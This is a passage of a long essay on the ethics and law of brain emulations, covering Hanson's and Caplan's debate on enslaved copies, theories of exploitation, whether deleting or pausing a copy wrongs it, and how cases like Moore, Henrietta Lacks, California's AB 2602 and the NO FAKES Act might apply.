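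Caplan answered this in his June 2016 review for Econlib, arguing that employers today do not use pain because their workers would quit, so we can learn little from studies of free workers about people who cannot quit. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb while fearing execution if they failed. Hanson replied that slave labour under Stalin and Hitler was not known for its productivity. Both points seem fair, since terror can evidently produce skilled work but has done so only in unusual cases.

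Even if Hanson is right about pain, he has mostly shown that an owner would do better to reward a copy of Ana than to torture it. A well-rewarded copy would still be a slave if it could not leave. Hanson also argues that ownership damages motivation, so employers could get nearly everything they wanted by keeping copies in debt instead. That would be an improvement on ownership, but a copy that could never repay its debt might notice little difference.

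Hanson also considers why slavery was common in the past. Slaves came mostly from war. High interest rates made it unprofitable to raise slave children for years before they could work, so slave populations usually dwindled until the next war. The American South was an exception, with low interest rates, a long peace and a ban on importing slaves. Today stronger states, fewer wars, better credit, automation and more complex jobs discourage slavery. Hanson expects most of these trends to continue in a world of emulations. Falling incomes would once have pushed more people into slavery, but a poor copy could run more slowly instead and stay free. He concedes that watching workers and stopping them from escaping would become easier.

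*Robin Hanson on Slavery* (Hansen, 2016), by an economic historian, corrects some of this history. Hanson had written that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the American South, but the paper puts the figure at between 25% in Tennessee and 57% in South Carolina. It adds that well-developed credit markets helped planters buy slaves. This makes it doubtful that better credit would protect copies, since a bank willing to lend a copy the money to buy its freedom might also lend a firm the money to buy the copy.

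Copying also removes the difficulty of raising a slave from birth. Hanson accepts that if slavery were legal, one productive slave could be copied to fill a whole sector of the economy, and that full control of the worker would probably suit some jobs. He allows that there could be some slaves, but sees no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves.

His best argument comes from the wage forecast. He told io9 that slavery brings little profit when wages are near subsistence. If a lawyer's work sells for $60 an hour and her copy costs $6 an hour to run, an enslaved copy earns its owner $54 an hour. If free copies do the same work for $6.06, the owner earns six cents an hour, which is less than a guard or a lawsuit would cost.

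But this gives no protection at the start, when profits are largest and the law is least settled. It also depends on what free copies would insist on. If they all insisted on nights off, a slave that worked every hour it ran would save its owner $4 an hour, two thirds of the cost. An owner could therefore profit by denying a copy rest, even when wages are near subsistence.

### Watching workers who think faster

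Caplan's fourth step requires owners to know what their workers are doing. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that they could. Hanson expects a typical office worker to run about a thousand times faster than a human. If the owner checks once a day, almost three years pass for the worker between checks. McCluskey compares such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, who were not obvious candidates for slavery. He thinks the fastest managers would work for thousands of years between checks. A human who insisted on approving their decisions would lose to a company that trusted its managers, or to one that emulations had founded for themselves.

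The owner could hire fast copies to watch the other copies. McCluskey expects those overseers to sympathize with the workers, as human managers do. Caplan might reply that the owner would pick overseers who lacked sympathy, as he says plantation owners did in the South. Copying would make this easier, because the owner would need to find only one such overseer and could then copy that one.

Owners could also run copies more slowly. Hanson estimates that doubling a copy's speed doubles the cost of its hardware, so a thousand copies at human speed cost about the same as one copy at a thousand times human speed. Ana's firm could therefore check leases at a pace a supervisor could follow and pay about the same per lease. It would be at a disadvantage only in work that has to happen in sequence, such as a negotiation with a much faster opponent.

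McCluskey also points out that employers would know a copy's abilities only if its tasks stayed much the same. Employers could learn from thirty frightened copies how many leases Ana can review in a day, but not how long she should take over a new kind of dispute. So the objection is strong for fast copies with varied jobs, but weak for a copy that drafts standard leases at ordinary speed.

### Groups that accept deletion

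Shulman describes a *superorganism*, a group of related emulations that would need no owner or guard. Each member is ready to sacrifice itself for aims the whole group shares. The group regularly saves its members' states, runs a copy from the most productive saved state for each short task, and deletes that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

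The group could also experiment on itself by teaching thousands of copies in different ways, testing them all, using the best as the starting point for the next generation and deleting the rest. To ensure its members' loyalty, it could test a saved copy in staged situations and then run any number of copies from that saved state. Each would agree to end before its experiences could change its mind.

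Shulman thinks some people alive today hold views that would let their copies accept deletion. Someone who agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking, as long as another copy carried on. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her commitments.

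Competition would then favour the groups such people formed. In the example, a member that runs only while it works costs $2 an hour, and a copy that wants free evenings costs $6. Suppose the groups start so many copies that the rent on a computer doubles to $4. An hour of work then costs $4 from a member and $12 from the other copy. If the work sells for $5, the copy that wants free evenings can no longer pay for its computer, even though nobody has enslaved it or ordered its deletion. Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market in this way. A country that restricted them might fall so far behind that it had to give up its rules, or it might lose a war to a power that could accept the destruction of nine tenths of its population and replace them afterwards.

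Whether the group's members are free depends on what happens to a copy that changes its mind. If it can leave the group and go on living, it resembles a volunteer in a dangerous service. If the group deletes any copy that hesitates, the survivors' agreement is no better evidence of free consent than a yes that a firm got by asking repeatedly. Shulman's method makes it harder to tell whether the members are free, because it is designed to end each copy before it has second thoughts.

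Hanson doubts that superorganisms would spread so far. He argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values have always been easier to maintain in a small team than in a nation. A group that kept returning to one saved copy would also lose what the others had learned, because nobody may know how to merge a copy that has mastered tax law with one that has mastered shipping. He thinks ordinary contracts would secure most of the same gains. Before a copy was made, the original could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay. But the same doubts apply again about whether the original's agreement binds the copy.

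### Is a subsistence wage exploitation?

Now suppose Hanson is right and the copies are free. A copy of Ana hears the truth about its situation, accepts a job at $6.06 an hour, and may quit to look for another. If it finds none, its savings soon run out. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, reports that an emulation that could no longer earn its subsistence would "die" by erasure. The copy prefers the job to erasure, and the firm would rather have the copy than not, so both gain.

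Several philosophers think that people can exploit each other even when both agree and both gain. For example, a driver slides into a ditch on an empty road, and a tow-truck owner who usually charges $100 asks for $1,000. She gladly pays to avoid a freezing night in the car, but he has still taken unfair advantage of her. In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer measured the unfairness of such a deal by comparing its price with the price in a competitive market, where nobody could profit from the other person's special difficulties.

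Oddly, Wertheimer's test implies that copies can stop being exploited without any change in their pay or hours. While clients still pay $59 an hour, other law firms would offer Ana's copies far more than $6 if they could bid for them, so a firm that paid only $6 would be exploiting them. Once copies of other lawyers have brought the price of the work down, $6 is the competitive wage, and paying it is no longer exploitation. Wertheimer could accept this, because his test concerns whether one party takes advantage of the other's weakness and does not guarantee that the market is just.

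Ruth Sample set a stricter standard in *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003). She argued that we exploit people when we profit from them in a way that fails to respect their value, for example by using their unmet needs as a bargaining tool. A copy needs a computer as a person needs food, and it accepts $6 because it will otherwise lose its computer. But a firm that earns six cents an hour cannot afford to pay much more. Its clients could, since they are saving about $54 an hour, but no single client set the wage.

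Hillel Steiner argued in *A Liberal Theory of Exploitation* (1984) that a worker is exploited when she gets less than she would have got if nobody had earlier violated somebody's rights. On this view, enslaving some copies can make the wages of free copies exploitative. If pirates and slave owners sell legal work at $2 an hour and free copies have to give up their evenings to compete, a scrupulous employer who pays the going rate still benefits from the slavery.

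Hanson points out that subsistence would be more comfortable for copies than it has been for people. They need not suffer hunger, illness or dirt, and good virtual scenery would take little computing compared with a mind. He adds that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied that no parent would find this comforting. The comfort is real, but a copy's scarcest good is time, because an evening in a virtual penthouse would use as much computing as an evening at work.

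A firm that starts a copy chooses whether it wakes with savings, with nothing or in debt, whereas an ordinary employer's workers are usually poor before she hires them. A firm that makes a copy poor and then employs it profits from a need the firm created. That seems to be exploitation even if the firm pays the competitive wage and the copy is glad of the work.

A trust fund like the one for Mira's copies would let copies keep running without working. Setting aside a free month of computing for every month a copy worked would add $1,440 to its monthly cost and raise the price of its work from $6 an hour to $12. Clients would still pay a fifth of what a human lawyer charges, so copies would not lose their jobs to humans, but they might lose them to copies from a firm that left out the free month and charged $6. Hanson similarly told io9 that he expects minimum wages to put the places that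 adopt them at a disadvantage and to tempt businesses to run copies in secret.

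## Is it wrong to delete, pause or reset a copy when its work is done?

A firm that ends its copies after each shift could cut the cost of their labour to about a third, so competition would lead firms to end a great many copies. Hanson predicts in his chapter summaries for *The Age of Em* that short-lived copies would do most of the work in an economy of emulations, often on tasks that take an hour. Ending such copies might wrong them even if they were comfortable throughout their lives.

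Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. These harms nearly always occur together when a human dies, but Sandberg thinks emulations could have "partial deaths". For example, an emulation might take a fatal risk and then be restored from a backup without its memories since the last save. When the firm deletes one of Ana's copies, the copy need not feel anything, and its character and nearly all its memories survive in Ana. But the copy's own experience ends, and its month of separate memories is lost.

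### Forgetting a party

In 1994, Hanson argued for treating the deletion of a copy as a small loss. He imagined being able to make a copy that might earn a lot but would probably run out of money and lose its computer. Many people would refuse because they dread what they would call death. Others would think it hardly worse than being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. In a passage from his book quoted in Reason, he says that erasing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, but that deleting one made a few hours ago would usually be "a rather small loss". Reason's reviewer was skeptical of this claim.

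The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests something similar in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). If other copies exist, someone can restore the deleted one from backup, so deleting it seems at worst like property damage. Deleting the last copy should count as murder, because it would deprive society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. But this reason covers only the loss to other people, and killing a hermit with no friends or useful knowledge still deprives him of his life. A backup is also never quite up to date. Ana's scan would restore the woman who walked into the clinic, without the month that the deleted copy lived.

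Hanson concluded that soldiers with recent backups would have no need to fear death in war. The blog Exolymph (2016) objected that a soldier who is restored from a backup has still died, because going back to an earlier copy is not the same as continuing to live. The post calls this obvious, but Hanson argues that it isn't.

A post on the blog Nintil reconstructs Hanson's argument. In one case, someone goes to a party and later forgets it, and nobody has died. In another, an emulation starts a copy, which does some work and ends while the emulation carries on. Hanson links these with a third case, in which the emulation goes into storage while the copy works and wakes up after the copy has ended. As at the party, only one person is active at a time, and the emulation wakes with a gap in its memory. If nobody died in this case, it is hard to see why somebody should die just because the emulation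 stays awake while the copy works.

Nintil replies that the middle case mixes up two stories. In one, a person goes away, does something and forgets it. In the other, one person sleeps while a second person works and then ceases to exist. The stories match only if a person is a pattern of information, so that copying makes her larger and deleting a copy makes her smaller. Nintil thinks it more plausible to tie each self to the fairly constant physical thing that has its experiences.

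This shows that Hanson's argument relies on his view of what a person is, which is the point in dispute. But Nintil's alternative has an odd result for software, because whether a copy dies depends on which computer the firm uses. On that view, a copy reset on the same computer has only forgotten something, since the physical thing persists, but the copy dies if the firm loads the saved state onto another computer and wipes the first one.

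A better distinction between the cases is whether the lost period has later effects. The party guest wakes up with a headache and perhaps a vague dislike of someone she can't remember meeting, because her brain in the morning developed from her brain at midnight. A reset copy develops from the saved state, so nothing it did or felt during the month affects what it does next. That difference seems slight when the lost period is an hour.

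### Losing a future

Bradley and Saad, by contrast, object to Emma's makers deleting the many versions of her. They accept that a person might survive losing some memories, or even splitting in two. But Emma's makers delete whole copies and leave nothing of the person behind, and common-sense morality holds that destroying a person usually wrongs her seriously.

Bradley and Saad also consider whether the company could plead self-defence, since a badly trained emulation could be dangerous. They reply that many of the deleted versions were too confused to threaten anyone, that killing the capable ones in advance would be like assassinating innocent scientists for what they might someday invent, and that the company created the danger itself. A more promising defence is that the company had made their lives so bad that ending them was a mercy, but a company that says this admits to the other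 mistreatment. Ana's firm could not use either defence, because a contented copy that drafts leases isn't dangerous and wouldn't be better off dead.

The firm has an answer that Emma's makers lack, because Emma has no original who goes home with her memories. Not everyone would accept it. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, reports that some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, and that ending it would be a death. On its last afternoon, a copy might be looking forward to dinner and wondering whether the roses need pruning. The firm can truthfully say that Ana will eat the dinner and prune the roses, but the copy was looking forward to doing these things itself.

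### Three accounts of what the copy loses

Thomas Nagel argued in his essay *Death* (1970) that death is bad because it deprives us of good things. On this *deprivation account*, a deleted copy loses whatever good life it would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad point out that this could make an emulation's death much worse than a typical human's, since software might run indefinitely. The firm might answer that a month is the natural lifespan of a short-lived copy. Nagel considered a similar point about human mortality and wasn't persuaded, because a person's own sense of her life includes no such limit. The firm also chose the copy's limit, so it isn't a natural one.

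Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), also starts from the future the victim loses, but he discounts it if the victim has only weak links to the person who would have lived it. He uses this idea of *time-relative interests* to explain why a newborn's death may be less bad for it than a young adult's death is for her, although the newborn loses more years. The discount doesn't apply to an hour-old copy, because the copy wakes up with an adult's plans and character and is as closely linked to its own next year as Ana is to hers. McMahan also thinks that rational concern for one's own future depends on enough of the same brain continuing to exist. A copy has no brain, so his account would need some adjustment, but the natural substitute is the copy's own running system rather than Ana's brain.

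Parfit thought psychological connection is what matters in survival, whoever carries it on. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he describes sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. If he solved a practical problem in that half hour, he would have to write himself a letter about it, as if to somebody else. He compared this to being a person who will soon die but has a living replica. He thought the dying person's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival if the two separated ten minutes or ten days ago, but not nearly as good if they separated forty years ago, though still better than ordinary death.

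Holden Karnofsky similarly writes on his blog Cold Takes that he would care about copies of himself as he cares about his future selves. If surgeons joined each half of his brain to half of someone else's, he would care about the two resulting people more than about strangers but less than about himself an hour from now.

The table assumes that Ana is alive and well, and that the copy would have had forty more good years from whenever the firm deletes it.

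| Account | One hour after divergence | One month | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagel: deprivation | Very bad, since it loses forty good years | Just as bad | Just as bad |
| McMahan: time-relative interests | Very bad, since it has an adult's links to those years | Just as bad | Just as bad, unless its links to its future have weakened |
| Parfit: what matters comes in degrees | About as bad as forgetting an hour | Somewhat worse, since a month of memories and any new plans are lost | Much closer to an ordinary death, since Ana has lived a different decade |

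The time since the copy diverged from the original matters a great deal to Parfit, who asks how much of the copy continues elsewhere, but little to Nagel and McMahan, who ask what the copy would have had if it had kept running.

Parfit's account has an awkward consequence when there are many copies. Suppose Ana dies the day after her scan and the firm deletes her thousand copies one after another at the end of their month. On his account, each of the first 999 deletions is a minor loss because someone very like the deleted copy remains, but the thousandth is a death. Yet the last copy had the same kind of month as the others and wanted the same things from the future. The firm could also turn a serious wrong into a trivial one by keeping a single copy running, which seems too easy.

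These accounts measure how bad an ending is for the copy, but an ending can be wrong even when the loss is small. A woman killed at ninety loses less than a woman killed at twenty, but few people think killing her is a lesser crime. McMahan himself thinks the wrongness of killing a person depends on the respect we owe her, not on how much she loses. So even if an hour-old copy has little to lose on Parfit's view, the firm would need a good reason to end it when it asks to go on.

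### Does the copy's own attitude decide the matter?

Hanson expects emulations to think of a short-lived copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. If they all felt that way, objecting on their behalf might seem fussy. According to Reason, Hanson suggests that emulations would mock such squeamishness about death.

Competition would make copies calm about being ended, just as it would favour the groups Shulman describes, whether or not the copies were right about what they lose. Their calm would therefore be poor evidence that ending them is harmless. Our own horror of death presumably has an evolutionary explanation too, so it is not much evidence that ending a copy is harmful.

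A respondent to the biostasis survey noticed a related difficulty. If someone enthusiastic about surviving by emulation has himself emulated, a faithful emulation will be enthusiastic too, "by definition". Its enthusiasm shows that the copying worked, but not that the man survived.

Still, a copy's attitude can make it permissible to switch it off, even if that attitude can't determine what the copy loses. A competent patient may refuse treatment that would save her life, and her doctors must respect this even if they think she is making a terrible mistake. Similarly, a copy that regards Ana's life as its own could give the firm permission to switch it off, but the firm would no longer have that permission if the copy changed its mind in the last five minutes.

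Agreement before copying is less useful for ending a copy than for the work itself. When Ana agrees that each copy will end, she may be thinking of a group of people, one of whom will go home. On the last afternoon, the copy knows it isn't that person, and even someone who sincerely accepted the plan might react badly to such important new information. Reason's reviewer expects the ending of copies to be a huge source of conflict, but notes that copies with only enough computing time for their tasks would have little chance to work out how to avoid it. If copies didn't resist, this lack of time might be the reason.

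Sandberg raises a harder case, in which an emulation volunteers for a painful and even lethal experiment, expecting a backup to replace it. Today's rules on self-experimentation would forbid this, though he observes that views about acceptable risk have changed over time. The volunteer may think the arrangement is excellent because the backup will wake up with no memory of the pain, but the copy in the experiment still suffers all of it and does not become the backup. If that copy asks to stop, the experimenter should stop, even though the volunteer agreed beforehand.

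For ordinary work, the firm could ask each copy at the end whether it wants to continue. If most copies shared Hanson's attitude, few would say yes, and keeping those few would cost little.

### Slow retirement

Copies could be kept in Hanson's cheap retirement, running at a thousandth of human speed. At the earlier figure of $1,752 each, retiring all of Ana's thousand copies would cost $1.75 million. That would add $7.30 to the price of each hour they worked, more than the $6 the hour costs in computing. If only 20 of them asked to go on, retiring those 20 would add about 15 cents an hour.

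But the savings would not give the copy a long life. Hanson warns in his summaries that a slow copy's expected lifespan depends on how long the surrounding civilization stays stable. If the data centre lasted a century, the copy would experience about 36 days. It would also have trouble interacting with people, since an hour's dinner with Ana's husband would last less than four seconds for the copy. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that Sandberg raised the issue of "time-rate rights", asking whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can deal with everyone else.

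A copy could spend the same money differently. If the cost of running it is proportional to its speed, $17.52 a year buys nearly nine hours of experience at any speed. The copy could stay in storage for most of the year and then run at human speed for one day, long enough for a proper conversation. It would miss most of the world's news but could keep up a friendship. Reason mentions a version of this arrangement, in which an archived emulation wakes up from time to time to see what has happened.

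### When a pause becomes a deletion

Storing a copy with no date for waking it costs even less. People who preserve bodies in the hope of revival define death in a way that makes such storage look harmless. According to the online forum LessWrong, *information-theoretic death* happens only when the information needed to reconstruct a person no longer exists, even in principle. By that standard, a stored copy is alive in the sense that matters, or at least not dead.

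Pausing a copy has advantages over deleting it. The firm can reverse a pause, and a copy paused overnight loses almost nothing. A paused copy doesn't age, get bored or feel a gap, but that would be equally true if nobody ever restarted it. On the deprivation account, a copy that never runs again loses exactly what a deleted copy loses, because it can't do or enjoy anything while it is stored on a disk. The only difference is the chance that someone will restart it.

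That chance may be small. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that the file is lost through bankruptcy, decay or carelessness, and a 0.1% chance that somebody decides to restart it. The copy then has about a 9% chance of ever waking up. That is better than no chance, but a holder who stores copies on those terms should not describe them as resting. A genuine pause would have a date or condition for restarting, money set aside for the computing, and a person responsible for restarting the copy.

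Bradley and Saad doubt that backups would solve the problem for Emma. They ask how a company would decide when to save her and what would stop anyone from eventually destroying the backups. They also argue that saving more versions might avoid wrongful destruction only by causing more wrongful creation. That last worry doesn't apply to a copy that has already lived its month, because storing it creates nobody new, but the other two do. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to archive themselves at least once every five minutes of experience, and promising to keep every saved state forever would be absurd. A reasonable rule would protect the latest state of a copy that has lived its own life and wants to continue.

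Some copies would rather be deleted than stored. Someone could steal a file at any time during two centuries of storage, and a copy that understands this may prefer deletion to, say, a 9% chance of waking up among strangers. A holder who stored it anyway, to avoid the unpleasantness of deleting it, would be putting his own comfort above its wishes.

### Merging the memories back

Deletion would be much easier to defend if Ana could absorb each copy's memories at the end of the month, because on Parfit's view she would then carry on the one part of the copy that she now lacks.

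Nobody knows how to merge copies, and being able to emulate brains would not be enough to learn how. Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers can copy a brain without understanding how it is organized, and his summaries allow only a limited set of small adjustments. In 1994 he expected merging to come when people understand brains well enough to modify them substantially, a point he thought would end the age of emulations.

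Merging the memories of two copies would be difficult because a brain doesn't keep each memory in a separate place. Learning changes the strengths of many synapses, and each synapse helps to store many memories. Two copies that had spent a month on different contracts would have changed many of the same synapses in different ways. Averaging the strengths could easily spoil both sets of memories, and perhaps older ones that relied on the same synapses. Two edited versions of a document are easier to combine because a change to page 3 doesn't affect page 40.

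Even perfect merging would cause problems at this scale. Ana would wake up with 83 years of memories of working on leases, twice as much experience as she had before, and we could fairly ask whether she had survived. Merging would also require her consent, and she might agree to take back one copy's month but not a thousand. A copy that wanted a future of its own would still lose it by being merged.

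In the meantime, a copy can write a letter, as Parfit did when he took his sleeping pills. It could tell Ana what it worked out about her marriage or which clause she should stop using. This preserves very little, but it takes almost no effort, and some copies might care about it a great deal.

### Copies that come out wrong

The copies discussed so far have been healthy. Sandberg expects that early scans might be flawed and leave researchers with brain-damaged emulations they have a duty to look after. The researchers might not be allowed to switch such an emulation off, and he is uncertain whether they would be allowed to store it and try to make a better version.

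According to Hanson, a model that was nearly good enough but mishandled something like the way hormones regulate emotion would probably go mad or attempt suicide, as would a good model with no connection to the world. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, compares making the first conscious machines to engineering infants with mental impairments for research. Any ethics committee would reject such research on infants. He thinks the machines might feel their deficits much as the infants would, and they would have nobody on the committee to speak for them.

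If the first copy of Ana wakes up terrified and unable to form new memories, discovering again every few seconds that it doesn't know where it is, the engineers should pause it at once. Pausing stops the terror and leaves every other decision open, which no hospital can do for a patient in agony. A rule that forbids shutting down an emulation against its will would give little guidance here, since the copy may be unable to form a stable wish about anything.

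If the engineers can correct the fault, they should do so and let this same copy go on. The deprivation account explains why, since the copy would otherwise lose a good future. If they can't correct it, restarting the copy would only bring back the terror, so neither deletion nor storage deprives it of anything good. Storage is still the better choice, because somebody may find a repair later.

An alternative to repairing a damaged copy is to delete it and start a better one from the scan. On Parfit's view, this is nearly as good as a repair if the damaged copy has run for only a few minutes, because the new copy has everything worth keeping and the lost minutes were dreadful. It is much less satisfactory if the damaged copy has lived for a year, learned to cope and grown fond of its nurse. By then it has a life of its own, and starting a healthier copy of Ana would no more cure it than giving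 it a healthy twin would.

Some damaged copies would have lives worth living if someone looked after them, as many people with brain injuries do. Running one around the clock at human speed would cost at least $35 million a year at the computing prices estimated earlier for the first emulations. A laboratory might reasonably pause such a copy until hardware becomes cheaper, but only if it has already set aside the money to restart it. Otherwise the laboratory would be most likely to abandon its damaged copies when a successful one had made it rich.

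Ana could help decide, since she knows better than anyone what she would want in that condition. But she might also be embarrassed by the copy or frightened of it, so someone independent should have a say. The number of hard cases depends mostly on choices the laboratory makes in advance. It can give the first copy working eyes, ears and hands, run it for seconds before running it for hours, and stop it automatically at signs of panic. It can also find out why one copy failed before starting the next.

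## What does existing law offer, and what rules have been proposed?

No country has a law about emulations of people. If a firm misused Ana's scan, her lawyer would have to rely on laws about cells, faces and data. A lawyer for one of the copies would have a harder job, because she would first have to persuade a court that the copy was a person.

### Cells that outlived their owners

In 1976 John Moore, who had leukaemia, went to the University of California, Los Angeles, where Dr David Golde recommended removing his spleen. Golde used Moore's cells for research without his permission and established a cell line, a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The university patented the line and Golde licensed it for commercial development. For years Golde had Moore travel from Seattle to give more samples, without telling him about the commercial work.

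In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California held that Moore could not sue over the cells as stolen property, but could sue Golde for failing to disclose his research and financial interests when asking for consent to the operation. The majority reasoned that Moore had not expected to keep his spleen, and that the patented cell line was a product of the researchers' skill, distinct from the cells taken from his body. It also worried that a property right would let patients sue researchers who had received cells in good faith.

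If the clinic already meant to sell Ana's medical scan when it asked for her consent, she would have a good claim against her doctors under *Moore*. Her claim against the firm that bought the file would be much weaker, since the firm never treated her and had no duty to tell her anything. Justice Stanley Mosk complained in dissent that such a claim lets a patient refuse but not share in the profits.

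Ana has one argument that Moore lacked. Moore compared his cells to a celebrity's face, which California law already protected from commercial use. The majority replied that the proteins the researchers wanted, and the genes for making them, are the same in everyone. Ana's scan is valuable because it differs from everyone else's, so a court could accept *Moore* and still find for her. The firm would argue that the copies are a product of its engineers' skill, since they spent years getting the model to run.

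The family of Henrietta Lacks has got further by seeking profits instead of claiming the cells as property. In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her tumour without her knowledge, and these became the first human cells to grow continuously in a laboratory. Seventy years later her estate began suing companies for *unjust enrichment*, or keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Thermo Fisher Scientific settled in 2023 on secret terms. WTOP News' *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks’ estate over use of her ‘stolen’ cells* (2026) reports that Novartis also settled on secret terms in February 2026, and that suits against Ultragenyx and Viatris were continuing.

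The estate had asked for all of Novartis's net profits from the cells. Black Enterprise's *Henrietta Lacks Estate Wins Settlement Against Novartis* lists some of the products the estate named, including the cancer therapy Kymriah and the gene therapy Zolgensma. Because the two companies settled, neither case produced a ruling on what a company owes in such a situation. But the settlements suggest that a company may prefer to pay rather than defend its profits in court when everyone knows whose cells it used. A firm that bought a stolen scan of Ana would know whose it was as soon as it ran the first copy, because the copy could tell it her name.

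At the prices used earlier, a firm with the only scan of a contract lawyer would make a profit of about $12.7 million in a month from a thousand copies if it paid Ana nothing. If a court ordered the firm to hand this profit over to her, she would receive money that the copies had earned. Lacks's cells had no claim of their own on Novartis, so the courts have not had to decide how an original and her copies should divide such an award.

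### A face, a voice and a silent lawyer

Some legislatures have responded to actors' worries about digital copies. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a contract clause unenforceable when three conditions all hold: the clause allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a reasonably specific description of how the other party will use the replica, and the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union agreement covering them. New York has a similar rule.

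The California law covers contracts for "personal or professional services", so it could apply to a lawyer as well as an actor. It was meant to stop vague clauses such as one letting the firm use Ana's scan for "any lawful purpose". But the law defines a digital replica as a highly realistic imitation of someone's voice or visual likeness, and a copy that drafts leases need not speak or show a face. The law might well cover a phone call the copy made to a client in Ana's voice, but not the leases it drafted. It also wouldn't entitle Ana to any money, because it only stops the firm from enforcing the clause.

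The proposed federal NO FAKES Act has the same gap. According to Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert*, the bill, introduced in both chambers in May 2026, would protect everyone, famous or not, living or dead, against realistic computer-generated imitations of their "voice or visual likeness". A person could license this right during her life but could not sign it away permanently. If the bill passed, the firm could license Ana's likeness but not own it, though it could still own the file containing everything she knows about leases.

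Other provisions would help Ana if her copies appeared in public. According to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*, she could sue whoever produced or distributed the imitation and, without going to court, could have online platforms take it down. Accredited nonprofit universities would be exempt for non-commercial research, so one might be free to run a talking copy of her in an experiment.

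Congress had not passed the bill by late November 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The article also describes a long-running quarrel between Cruz and the bill's sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, over how to regulate AI. The bill will lapse if it is not enacted before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form their AI policy will take.

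The bill has powerful supporters, including Google, OpenAI and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* describes an essay by Lourd, who runs a large talent agency. In one of his examples, voice actors made recordings for research and later found that somebody had turned the recordings into commercial voice clones. Ana's case is similar, because her medical scan was later used to draft leases, but the bill would help her much less than it would help the voice actors.

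The bill could also hurt a copy. One of Ana's copies might get a recorded message out of the firm's computer, describing in its own voice how the firm treats it. Under the bill, the recording would seem to count as a realistic imitation of Ana in which the real Ana did not appear. If she found it embarrassing, she could ask the platform to remove it. Whoever posted it could file a counter-notice, and the platform would restore the recording if nobody sued within 14 days. The bill has no category for a speaker who sounds like Ana because it has her mind. Its exclusions for news and commentary might keep the recording online, but they are meant to protect the journalist who published it.

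### Deleting the data

Privacy law comes closer to protecting the scan itself. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to erase brain data that its headset had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws cover, and Californians can ask many companies to delete the personal data they hold.

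Both states define neural data as information from measuring the *activity* of the nervous system. A laboratory that recorded Ana's neurons firing would have neural data about her. A map of the connections between her neurons records structure, so it might fall outside the definition, although it would reveal far more about her than a headset could. Other parts of the same laws, such as those on health or biometric data, might cover the map.

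A right of deletion would give Ana what she needs if the firm had not yet started any copies. Once copies are running, the right becomes dangerous to them, because a running copy is full of personal information about Ana, and a company that took her request literally would delete the copy, whatever it wanted. The legislators who wrote these laws had no reason to expect that personal data might one day object to being deleted. An amendment could let her erase a scan but not an emulation that has started to run.

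### When does work count as slavery?

If the copies were people, the firm's treatment of them would closely fit the legal definition of slavery. The 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery as the status or condition of a person over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". The word "condition" extends the definition to people whom nobody legally owns. Without it, a country could comply just by abolishing legal ownership of people.

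The High Court of Australia applied this in 2008, when it restored Wei Tang's convictions for slavery. Tang ran a brothel in Melbourne and held five women who had agreed to come from Thailand for sex work. Each had to work off a debt of around A$45,000 by serving some 900 customers. The court decided that the women's agreement did not rule out slavery. It looked at Tang's power over them, including the power to treat them as things she had bought and to use their labour almost without limit.

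Ana's firm has those powers, and it can also make its workers forget yesterday or start a second one from a file, which no slave owner could do. Her signature would therefore be a weak defence to a charge of slavery, even apart from the philosophical doubts about contracts to enslave oneself. Whether the charge could apply at all depends on whether an emulation counts as "a person" under the convention.

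The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution bans slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime, without using the word "person". It binds private employers as well as governments. An animal rights group sued SeaWorld under the amendment in 2011 on behalf of five captive orcas. The judge dismissed the case the next year because he read the amendment as protecting only human beings.

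A copy's lawyer could argue that her client, unlike an orca, remembers living and voting as a human. She might also cite a 2014 case in which a New York appeals court refused to free a chimpanzee named Tommy. The court reasoned that a chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties or answer for its actions, but a copy of a contract lawyer obviously can. Neither ruling would bind a court dealing with emulations. The reasoning about duties in Tommy's case would favour the copy, but the reasoning about species in the orca case probably would not.

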